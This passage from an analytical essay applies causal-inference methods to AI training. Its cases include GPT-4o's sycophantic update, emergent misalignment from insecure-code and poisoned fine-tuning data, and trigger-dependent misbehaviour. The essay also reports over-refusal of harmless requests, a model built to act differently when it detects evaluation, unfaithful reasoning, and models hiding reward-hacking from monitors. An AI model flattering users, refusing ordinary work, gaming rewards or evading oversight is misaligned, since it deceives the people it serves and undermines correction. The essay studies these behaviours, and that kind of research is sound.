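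A mediator can also be a bad choice because it overlaps with the training feature. Imai and colleagues found an example in a study by Cox and Katz of why incumbents, politicians who already hold office, tend to win elections. Cox and Katz suggested that incumbents scare off good challengers, and used the difference in experience between the two candidates as their mediator. But holding office counted as experience, so being an incumbent changed the mediator even if the challenger stayed the same. When Imai and colleagues measured only the challenger's experience, the path through challengers explained much less of the growth in the incumbents' advantage. Similarly, if a researcher scored a model's "safety awareness" partly by whether it uses the stock phrases from its safety training, the training would raise the score by definition.

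### One label for different procedures

Mediation analysis also assumes that X = 1 means the same thing for every model, an assumption Ermakoff attributes to variable-centred research in general. This is doubtful for post-training. Two developers may both report training a model with human feedback, although one paid crowdworkers to compare answers to everyday questions and the other hired security specialists to judge answers to attacks. They may also have used different rewards, and one may have collected a hundred times as many judgements.

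Xue and colleagues showed how much such details can matter by fine-tuning the same Llama model in two ways. They used the same harmful requests and refusals both times but changed the harmless examples. For one version, they used about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. For the other, they used 248 that they had built from the harmless parts of the harmful requests.

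| | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, across three benchmarks | 80–86% | 0–1.4% | 2.1–8.0% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |

One version has learned to refuse nearly everything, including arithmetic, while the other can mostly tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A dataset of models would probably record both as safety fine-tuned, and both would appear to confirm that the fine-tuning works.

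The form of the answers used in safety training also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates these answers into a statement of refusal and an explanation of the reason for it, and reports that the refusal statement contributes significantly to models' refusals of harmless requests. Two developers could train on the same requests and still get different behaviour because only one of them included refusal statements in the answers.

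As with web text, the coefficient for such a label averages over different procedures. Suppose one procedure lowers harmful answers by 25 points and another by 5. The coefficient will be about −20 if three quarters of the trained models in a sample had the better procedure, and about −10 if only a quarter did. Two sound studies could therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of two just because they included different developers, and a new developer couldn't use either estimate to predict the effect of its own version.

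Researchers can split the label into separate variables for who gave the feedback, which requests it covered and how much of it there was. But developers publish few of these details, and in a sample of a few dozen models, no two would share the same complete description.

### Telling mechanisms apart by behaviour

So far the examples have used one overall score for each model. The best reply to the argument is that researchers can test a model under several conditions and look at the pattern of its scores. In the halved-harm example, they only need to sort the test prompts by wording, and adding harmless prompts makes the difference even clearer:

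| Prompt | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the wording | 20% harmful answers | Refuses |
| Harmful, without the wording | 20% harmful answers | 40% harmful answers |
| Harmless, with the wording | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmless, without the wording | Answers | Answers |

This assumes that mechanism A doesn't affect harmless requests. With 100 harmful prompts of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the first two rows would be under 6 points, so testing one model would be enough to distinguish a 40-point difference from no difference.

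The same idea works in a comparison of many models. Let W be 1 for prompts that contain the wording, and fit

Y = a + bX + cW + dXW

to the harmful prompts. Under A, b is −20 and d is 0, because the training helps equally with and without the wording. Under B, b is 0 and d is −40. The researchers don't have to train anything or look inside a network, and they can do this with models that developers have already released.

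*XSTest* (2023) is a test suite built this way. It has 250 safe prompts, many of which resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts made by changing safe ones as little as possible. For instance, a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) becomes one about killing a person. A model that has learned to refuse at the word "kill" will refuse both questions, and a model that complies with everything will fail on the unsafe prompts.

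Researchers can also test a model further from its training data. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares how well a model learns a behaviour from examples alone and from training that includes the reason for it. One experiment trained a model to put the final answer to a maths problem in a box, then tested whether it also did this outside maths. The paper reports that training with the reason generalises better. Scores on maths problems alone could not have shown whether the behaviour carried over.

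This approach works when the candidate mechanisms predict different behaviour on prompts that a researcher can write and thinks to try. Sometimes a researcher is unlikely to think of them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, and its TruthfulQA score matched that of the original model. But when a user claimed to be bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The researchers knew to ask about fishing because they had made the training data. An outsider would have had little reason to try it. Developers have an advantage because they can search their own data for unusual features and write prompts that share them.

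A company that serves a model can avoid some of the guesswork by testing it on a random sample of real requests. In the halved-harm example, this would show whether the rate is 20% or 38%, even if no one had thought of mechanism B. But the result would hold only as long as people kept using the model in the same way, and outsiders rarely have access to such a sample.

A comparison also requires models to behave in tests as they do in ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers models whose behaviour depends on signs that they are being tested, whether or not they intend to deceive. He argues that a finite set of tests can then only narrow the possibilities to a group of models that behave alike in those tests but may differ elsewhere. To show that such a model is possible, he fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled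 an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. This doesn't show that commercial models do the same, and Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find failures and measure behaviour in the situations they cover. But if two mechanisms produce the same answers on every prompt tried so far, we can tell them apart only with evidence about the training or the inside of the network.

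## Does a close study of one model reveal the mechanism?

A case study can provide evidence that a table of scores leaves out, such as the order of events, the developer's documents and the steps between a change in training and a change in behaviour. How much it reveals depends on how many of those steps anyone recorded. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o sycophantic, and within a week it had published two accounts of what happened. They explain a lot about the sequence of events but much less about the mechanism.

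### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the two accounts, describes how the company updates such a model. Staff fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Staff often test many small adjustments to this process separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it before launch.

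The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its launch process had no test for it, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly look for it. The company decided to launch because users had responded well.

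| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night changes its system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
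| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account |

According to OpenAI, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI's explanation changed somewhat between its two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Three days later, it gave an "early assessment" that each of the changes had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had likely amplified the shift.

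A small calculation shows how this could work. Let P be an answer's score from the primary signal, U its score from user ratings, and w the weight on the ratings. The total reward is

R = (1 − w) × P + w × U.

Suppose a candid answer has P = 0.8 and U = 0.5, while a flattering one has P = 0.6 and U = 0.9. With w = 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours candour. With w = 0.4, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery. Two changes that each moved 0.2 of the weight from the primary signal to something that rewards flattery as the ratings do could therefore be harmless on their own but make training favour the flattering answer when combined. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI gives no real weights or scores in either account.

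### From the reward to the behaviour

The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the behaviour. Users met the sycophancy when they got the new version, and OpenAI describes the answers as more balanced since it restored the old one. But this is evidence about the whole bundle of changes. For the user ratings to have been responsible, at least four things must have happened:

1. In the ratings that OpenAI used, people favoured agreeable answers.
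2. The new signal led agreeable answers to earn more total reward than candid answers to the same prompts.
3. Training on that reward changed something inside the network.
4. That change made the model more agreeable in ordinary conversations.

On the first step, OpenAI reports only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. The second step is OpenAI's belief about its own training, and it has published no rewards to support it. Nobody has publicly observed the third step. Users saw the behaviour in the fourth, but nobody has publicly traced it to a particular change in the network. OpenAI doesn't give a rate of sycophantic answers for the two versions, so outsiders can't say how large the effect was.

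The most useful missing evidence is a run in which OpenAI repeats the update without the ratings reward. If the resulting model were just as sycophantic, the ratings would not have been necessary to cause the problem. OpenAI reports no such run in either account. It does say that each change looked beneficial on its own, but this doesn't show that only the combination was harmful. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so one change could have caused the whole problem and still have looked beneficial in every test the company ran.

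Different mechanisms inside the network could also produce the same behaviour. The model might have learned to work out what a user wants to hear, or it might have become warmer towards everyone, with agreement as a side effect. The first kind of model would praise a business plan to its author and criticise it to the author's rival, while a generally warm model would praise it to both. Memory could also lead to sycophancy by giving the model more information about what a user already believes. OpenAI has seen memory make the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it broadly increases sycophancy.

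Writers can easily lose track of such gaps when they retell a case as a story. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, but this was only one part of OpenAI's tentative explanation. The item also reports that testers "had been told to focus on tone and style", whereas OpenAI wrote only that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both changes make the story easier to follow, because a wrong reward and a wrong instruction now explain everything, but neither adds evidence.

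### Four tests for a causal story

Political scientists use process tracing to judge how well evidence from one case supports a causal explanation. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) describes it as a search for diagnostic evidence, often about a sequence of events, and sets out four tests for assessing that evidence. The tests differ in whether failing rules out a hypothesis and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

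An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014) notes that these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic. We can make this explicit with Bayes' rule. If H is the hypothesis and E the evidence, then

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

Suppose we give hypothesis H a probability of 0.3, or odds of 0.3/0.7, which is about 0.43. Evidence that is four times as likely if H is true as if it is false raises the odds to 1.71, a probability of 0.63. Suppose instead that we start again from 0.3 and use a test that a true hypothesis passes 95% of the time and a false one 50% of the time. If H fails, we multiply the odds by 0.05/0.50 and the probability falls to about 0.04, whereas if it passes, the probability rises only to 0.45.

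The table starts from 0.3 each time. The pass rates are invented to show how the tests differ.

| Test | Passes if H is true | Passes if H is false | Probability after passing | Probability after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 40% | 1% | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A hoop test is mainly useful for eliminating a hypothesis, and a smoking-gun test for confirming one. A doubly decisive test does both, while a straw in the wind only slightly strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. Collier illustrates them with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a horse trainer is found with a shattered skull. One suspect, Simpson, carried a possible murder weapon, so he passes one hoop test and remains a suspect. He is also timid. If we assume that a timid man could never strike such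 a savage blow, he fails a second hoop test and we can rule him out. If we think it unlikely but possible, his timidity is only a straw in the wind. The kind of test his timidity provides therefore depends on what we already believe about timid people.

Before we apply the tests to GPT-4o, we need a hypothesis that competes properly with its rivals. Collier's suspects mostly exclude one another, but the *2019 Addendum* to his article, drawing on work by Zaks, points out that rival explanations can be true together. User ratings, memory and fresher data could all have contributed to the sycophancy. So let H be the claim that the update would not have become noticeably sycophantic without the ratings reward. H allows other changes to have contributed, and it is false only if the update would have become noticeably sycophantic anyway.

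H passes a hoop test, since the model became sycophantic after OpenAI added the reward. But every other change in the update passes the same test. The timing is equally likely whether H is true or false, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the probability of H stays at 0.3.

The A/B test is a "straw in the wind" test, which gives only weak evidence. We would expect users to like the model if the ratings reward had taught it to please people, but we would expect nearly the same if some other change had made it more agreeable. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.75, the result raises the probability of H from 0.3 to 0.34.

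Collier also discusses auxiliary outcomes, which are side effects that a cause should produce if it was at work. In the Holmes story, some sheep have gone lame because the trainer practised on them before trying to injure a horse. A reward based on thumbs-up clicks should likewise encourage other things people click on, such as a chatty tone. Some of OpenAI's testers were concerned about a change in tone and style. But OpenAI had set out to improve the model's default personality, so its tone might have changed without the ratings. If we treat this evidence as 1.2 times more likely under H, the probability of H rises to 0.38.

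These figures are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given H. Still, any reasonable figures would probably leave our confidence in H close to where it started. OpenAI's opinion deserves some extra weight because its staff could see records that outsiders couldn't, but they described it as an early assessment. Published training records could strongly support H if they showed flattering answers overtaking candid ones as soon as the new signal was added. Repeating the update several times with and without the ratings reward, and measuring sycophancy each time, would come close to either confirming H or ruling it out. It would still not show which route the effect took inside the network.

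We could also try to support H by eliminating its rivals, as Holmes does. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions one that people raised at the time, a change in the system prompt. If the prompt had been the sole cause, correcting it should have solved the problem. OpenAI changed the prompt on Sunday night and started to restore the old model on Monday. If it did so because the new prompt hadn't solved the problem, the rival fails a hoop test and we can discard it. But OpenAI may have restored the old model as a precaution, or before it knew how well the new prompt worked, in which case the evidence is only a straw in the wind. Elimination also requires a complete list of possible causes, which we don't have, because OpenAI's list of changes ends with "among others".

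### Comparing a few cases

A researcher who can't explain an outcome from one case may compare several. The philosopher John Stuart Mill formalised two ways of doing this in 1843. In the method of agreement, we look for cases that share an outcome and have only one earlier circumstance in common. If two sycophantic models came from different developers and had nothing in common except training on user ratings, we would conclude that the ratings caused the sycophancy. In the method of difference, we compare a case that has the outcome with one that lacks it. If they differ in only one other circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it.

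The two versions of GPT-4o differ in at least three ways, so the method of difference can't show which one explains the sycophancy. We also don't know that the use of ratings began with the April update. In its first account, OpenAI says it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to shape its models generally. If earlier versions had learned from such feedback in some form without becoming sycophantic, the relevant difference might be how much weight the feedback had, or how it combined with the other changes.

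Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), raises a more general objection. Mill's methods work by elimination, so one counterexample is enough to discard a possible cause. This inference is valid only if the outcome has a single possible cause, the cause always produces it, and we measure both without error. Otherwise we have to allow for chance by comparing probabilities.

Sekhon's main example concerns Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign threats contribute to social revolutions. Barbara Geddes tested the theory on Latin American countries, counting a country as threatened if it had lost a war and also been invaded or lost territory. She found seven such defeats without a revolution in the next 20 years, two revolutions without a defeat, and only one defeat followed by a revolution. Under Mill's rules, this eliminates foreign threat as a cause. Sekhon compared how often revolutions happened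 with and without a defeat. The rate after a defeat was 1 in 8. To estimate the rate without a defeat, he divided the history of four countries that had experienced neither a defeat nor a revolution into about 34 periods of 20 years. Adding the two revolutions without a defeat gave 2 in about 36, or 1 in 18. Revolutions were therefore more than twice as frequent after a defeat, so the data might support Skocpol's theory.

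They support her only weakly, though. If three revolutions fell at random among 44 periods, at least one would fall among the eight periods with a defeat about 46% of the time. Sekhon leaves open whether the difference is statistically significant. He also warns of a possible confounder, since a weak state may be more likely both to be attacked and to have a revolution.

Models involve chance as well, since copies trained on the same data can behave very differently, as Dubiński and colleagues found. Suppose that training on user ratings makes 60% of models sycophantic, compared with 30% of models without such training. If we pick one model of each kind, these are the possible results:

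| Model trained on ratings | Model not trained on ratings | Probability | Conclusion by Mill's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Not sycophantic | 42% | Ratings are the cause |
| Sycophantic | Sycophantic | 18% | Ratings are not the cause |
| Not sycophantic | Not sycophantic | 28% | Ratings are not the cause |
| Not sycophantic | Sycophantic | 12% | Ratings are not the cause |

The comparison would miss a real and fairly large effect 58% of the time, even though the models were perfectly matched in every other way.

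Geddes also criticised Skocpol for choosing countries because revolutions had happened there, and Sekhon agrees with her on this. Case studies of AI models carry the same risk. People wrote about the April update because it went wrong, whereas an update that used similar ratings without causing trouble would have attracted little attention. A collection of notorious failures therefore can't show how often the same training is harmless.

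### Choosing cases from a regression

Researchers can use a nested design to try to combine the strengths of both approaches. They first fit a regression across many cases, then choose a few for close study based on how far they fall from the fitted line. A case on the line has about the outcome the regression predicts, so it is a sensible place to check whether the proposed mechanism operated. A case far from the line may reveal a variable that the regression omits.

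For models, suppose a researcher knows what share of the reward came from user ratings in each of 40 models, and fits

rate of sycophantic answers = 10 + 0.3 × (share of reward from ratings),

with both in per cent. Two models each got 50% of their reward from ratings, so the regression predicts 25% for both. Model P is sycophantic in 25% of its answers and Model Q in 45%. In P, the researcher would look for signs that the ratings had taught the model to agree with people. In Q, they would look for something else that could explain the extra 20 points.

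They might discover that Q has a memory feature and P does not. Suppose they add memory to the regression and get

rate = 5 + 0.2 × (share of reward from ratings) + 30 × (1 with memory, 0 without).

The prediction for Q, previously the outlier, is now 5 + 10 + 30 = 45%, exactly what they observed. But the prediction for P, which they chose as typical, is 15%, which is 10 points too low, so P is now an outlier. If they had studied only P, they might have mistaken the effect of some other unrecorded cause for the usual effect of ratings. Rohlfing (2008), in *What You See and What You Get*, warns that in some circumstances a nested design can be no better than using one method alone, and can even be worse.

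Generalising from the case would be difficult even if the regression were correct. Kuehn and Rohlfing (2010), in *Causal Explanation and Multi-Method Research in the Social Sciences*, distinguish deterministic from probabilistic causal explanations. If an explanation is deterministic, the cause always has the same effect and a causal process links the two in every case, so we can learn a lot about other cases from one well-studied case. If it is probabilistic, the process is present in only some cases, so we can't infer what to expect in a particular case from a general pattern, or generalise to the population from a few cases. Kuehn and Rohlfing argue that choosing especially informative cases does not solve this problem. Hertog (2021) also treats causal generalisation from case studies as limited and conditional.

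Suppose we start by assuming that the share of models with a certain mechanism is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If we then pick one model at random and find the mechanism there, the probability that fewer than half of all models have it is still 0.5², or 25%. If we find it in all of three randomly chosen models, the probability falls to 0.5⁴, or about 6%. A few more cases therefore help considerably, provided that they don't all come from one model family.

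Models suit nested designs better than countries do in one respect, because researchers can obtain many of them and examine them in detail. From the 92 base models in Liu and colleagues' study, a team could pick some whose truthfulness scores the regression predicted well and some whose scores it predicted badly, each from a different family. It could then examine their training data where developers had published it, and copies saved during training where these exist. Researchers could not include GPT-4o in such a design. We have neither the weight that OpenAI gave to user ratings nor a measured rate of sycophancy, so we can't tell whether the April update would lie on the line or far above it.

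### Written reasoning as evidence

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to provide a record of the intermediate steps that case studies often lack. GPT-4o normally answered without writing out its reasoning, so there was no such record in April 2025. Models also learn to produce this text, so a model could reach an answer in one way and write down reasons that suggest another.

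In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

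We can treat the written reasoning as a process-tracing test. Let H be the claim that a hint changed Claude's answer, with a probability of 0.3 as before. If H is true, Claude credits the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time. Suppose it would do so only 1% of the time if the hint had made no difference. Reasoning that credits the hint then raises the probability of H to 0.91, so it is a smoking gun. Reasoning that leaves the hint out lowers the probability only to 0.25, so a researcher who found no mention of the professor would have learned very little.

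These rates depend on the task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that only justifies the answer. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the steps. The researchers found that models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing when the task required written reasoning. Agreeing with a user requires no calculation, so sycophancy may be one of the behaviours that are hardest to rule out when the written reasoning doesn't mention them.

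The rates also depend on how developers train the model. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote openly about its plans. When they heavily penalised such thoughts during training, the model learned to leave them out but continued to cheat. Anyone who uses written reasoning as evidence therefore needs to know whether the developer rewarded or penalised its content, another training detail that outsiders may not have.

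Even an accurate account of a model's reasoning would explain only how it got from a prompt to an answer. A sycophantic model might write that a user seems proud of a business plan and would welcome praise. This would be good evidence that the model had worked out what the user wanted to hear, rather than being equally warm towards everyone. But we would still not know which part of its training had taught it to protect the user's pride instead of pointing out the plan's weaknesses.

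## What do changes made to training and inside a model add?

In its accounts of the April update, OpenAI does not report training the model again without the ratings reward or examining its internals. Researchers have done both when studying emergent misalignment, in which misbehaviour learned from a narrow fine-tuning task spreads to unrelated conversations. They chose the training data, measured what it changed inside the model, and then directly altered the part that had changed to see whether the behaviour changed too.

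### From training data to behaviour

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the effect in GPT-4o and an open coding model. They had fine-tuned both on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and gets code with an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked neutral questions, such as what the model thought about humans and AIs. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did.

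Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on these experiments, describes several comparison models:

| Fine-tuning data | How it differs from the insecure code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Same requests, safe answers | Practically no misaligned answers |
| Insecure code on request | Same answers, but the user asks for insecure code and gives a reason | Practically none |
| Jailbreak data | Answers that accept harmful requests | Practically none on the neutral questions |
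| Insecure code after a trigger | Insecure only when the prompt contains a certain trigger | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |
| Number sequences | No code, only numbers written by a model told to be evil | Misaligned when the question is formatted like the training data |

The secure-code model rules out practice at writing code as the cause. The model trained on insecure code that users had requested is more surprising, because it learned from exactly the same answers as the misaligned model. If those answers don't cause misalignment when the user has asked for insecure code, the flawed code can't be the whole cause. This control is less clean than it first seemed, because Dubiński and colleagues later got some misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 after similar training by wording their questions like the training data. The jailbreak model shows that this misalignment differs from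 a general willingness to do harm on request, since the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests.

Evans suggests an explanation based on what training rewards. Suppose a model's answers are a mixture of those a good assistant would give and those a malicious character would give, with weight π on the malicious character. The probability of insecure code is then

P(insecure) = π × P(insecure | malicious) + (1 − π) × P(insecure | assistant).

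Suppose, with invented values, that π is 0.01 and that the malicious character would write insecure code 50% of the time and the assistant 2%. The probability of insecure code is then about 2.5%. Raising π to 0.5 increases it to 26%, so training on insecure code favours a larger π. The model could also learn to be malicious only when it writes code, but no example in the data penalises malice elsewhere. If the user has asked for insecure code, a good assistant would write it too, so raising π would barely change the probability. This explanation fits the results in the table, but those results are all about behaviour, and no one has observed π.

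### Finding a feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for something that could serve as π. To produce additional misaligned models, they first generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on correct ones did not.

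A layer's activations for one token form a list of thousands of numbers. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because the network uses it for many purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few ingredients from a large stock:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, and each d is a fixed direction, a list of the same length as h. Each a is the strength of that direction for the current token. Training pushes almost all the strengths to zero, so only a few directions describe each token. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature. The features have no labels, so people guess what each one stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active.

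Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and ranked the features by how much their average strength had increased. The top 1,000 went on to a second test called steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations at every token:

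h′ = h + s × d.

A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative s weakens it. The team limited the size of s so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that most changed the rate of misaligned answers.

The feature ranked tenth, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is active on prompts meant to get around safeguards by giving the model a role to play. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

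None of the nine features that increased more than number 10 made the final ten. If the researchers had used only the ranking, they would have reported nine features that were associated with misalignment but had less ability to cause it, or no ability at all.

Strengthening different features also produced different kinds of misbehaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while strengthening a satire feature could produce factual errors. The fine-tuned models showed mixtures of misbehaviour that matched no single feature. Wang and colleagues say that they have a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour, and that a complete account may require tracing the computation in more detail.

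### How much of the effect passes through the feature?

These experiments test three links by intervention. The researchers set the training data, so they can attribute changes in both behaviour (X → Y) and the feature (X → M) to the fine-tuning. They also set the feature directly by steering and observe the behaviour (M → Y). These results don't show that the fine-tuning changes behaviour mainly through the feature.

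Suppose fine-tuning raises the feature's average strength from 1 to 4 and the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 20%. Steering the strength down to −6 might reduce the rate to 2%, while returning the strength to 1 might reduce the rate only to 15%. The feature would then account for 5 of the 20 percentage points, even though strong steering removes 18. A strong push away from evil characters might suppress misalignment from any source, including sources other than this feature. To estimate the indirect effect, researchers therefore have to set M to the value it would have had without the training.

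Haseeb and Tahir (2026) came closer to this in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on three kinds of bad advice. In each resulting model, they selected five attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and replaced the heads' contributions with those from the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the original heads' contributions | Share removed |
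|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 41% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Extreme sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 73% |

If the original model gives no misaligned answers, the last column is the share of the total effect that passes through the five heads, and the remaining 25% to 59% must pass through other parts of the model. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had less effect, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result. Three of the five heads were the same in all three models, but the models started from the same base, so this overlap provides little evidence about Llama or GPT-4o.

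### Undoing the behaviour

Wang and colleagues also took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on good examples. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, because of a single ambiguous answer. (They count this as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four make 140.) Correct health advice worked nearly as well, with 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps.

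But the second round of training did not return the model to its original state. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had fallen but were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehaviour without undoing what the model first learned. Similarly, Dubiński and colleagues found that helpful chat in the training data could stop misalignment from showing up on standard questions without removing it.

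The training data may also partly explain the speed of the recovery. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found at first that a handful of good examples removed the misalignment. But when the researchers evened out a seemingly minor property of the training data without changing its meaning, models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. The internal signals they tracked, such as the size of the training updates, didn't reliably coincide with the changes in behaviour.

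The toxic persona feature could change before the model's behaviour did. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A developer could use the feature as an early warning, provided that it doesn't also become more active in models that turn out to be harmless. In the models the team examined, the increase in the feature's activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones.

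### Does the effect hold in other models?

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the comparison of secure and insecure code in four large models. GPT-4o scored the answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more aligned answers.

| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code | Insecure minus secure |
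|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | −51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | −28.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | −30.0 |

Training on insecure code lowered the score in every model. In Qwen3, training on secure code also lowered it, by 11 points, about a third of the 32-point drop after insecure code. Without the secure-code comparison, the security flaws would have seemed to cause the whole drop.

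The largest replication so far gives a more mixed picture. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models from four families on 13 datasets, and trained matched models on harmless answers for 12 of them. They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out prompts from the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of a misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, their score is

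(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that the fine-tuning used up. A rise in deception from 60% to 77%, for example, gives 0.17 / 0.40 = 0.425.

Average scores across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.306, four older Qwen and Gemma models scored between 0.197 and 0.236, and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.079. The matched models trained on harmless answers scored near zero. Emergent misalignment therefore also occurs in models from developers other than OpenAI, but the effect is much larger in some models than in others, and Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of the effect and the number of parameters.

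The extreme results need careful interpretation. Ministral lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8 was fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Because of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, the additions reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. The model may be resistant to emergent misalignment, or the training may have barely changed the parts that matter. Fine-tuning all its parameters would help to show which explanation is right. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

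The original result replicated poorly under these conditions. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the open models trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00, even though their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Costa and Vicente had found large drops with insecure code, but in much bigger models and with different training settings. The advice datasets generally had larger effects, as they had in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

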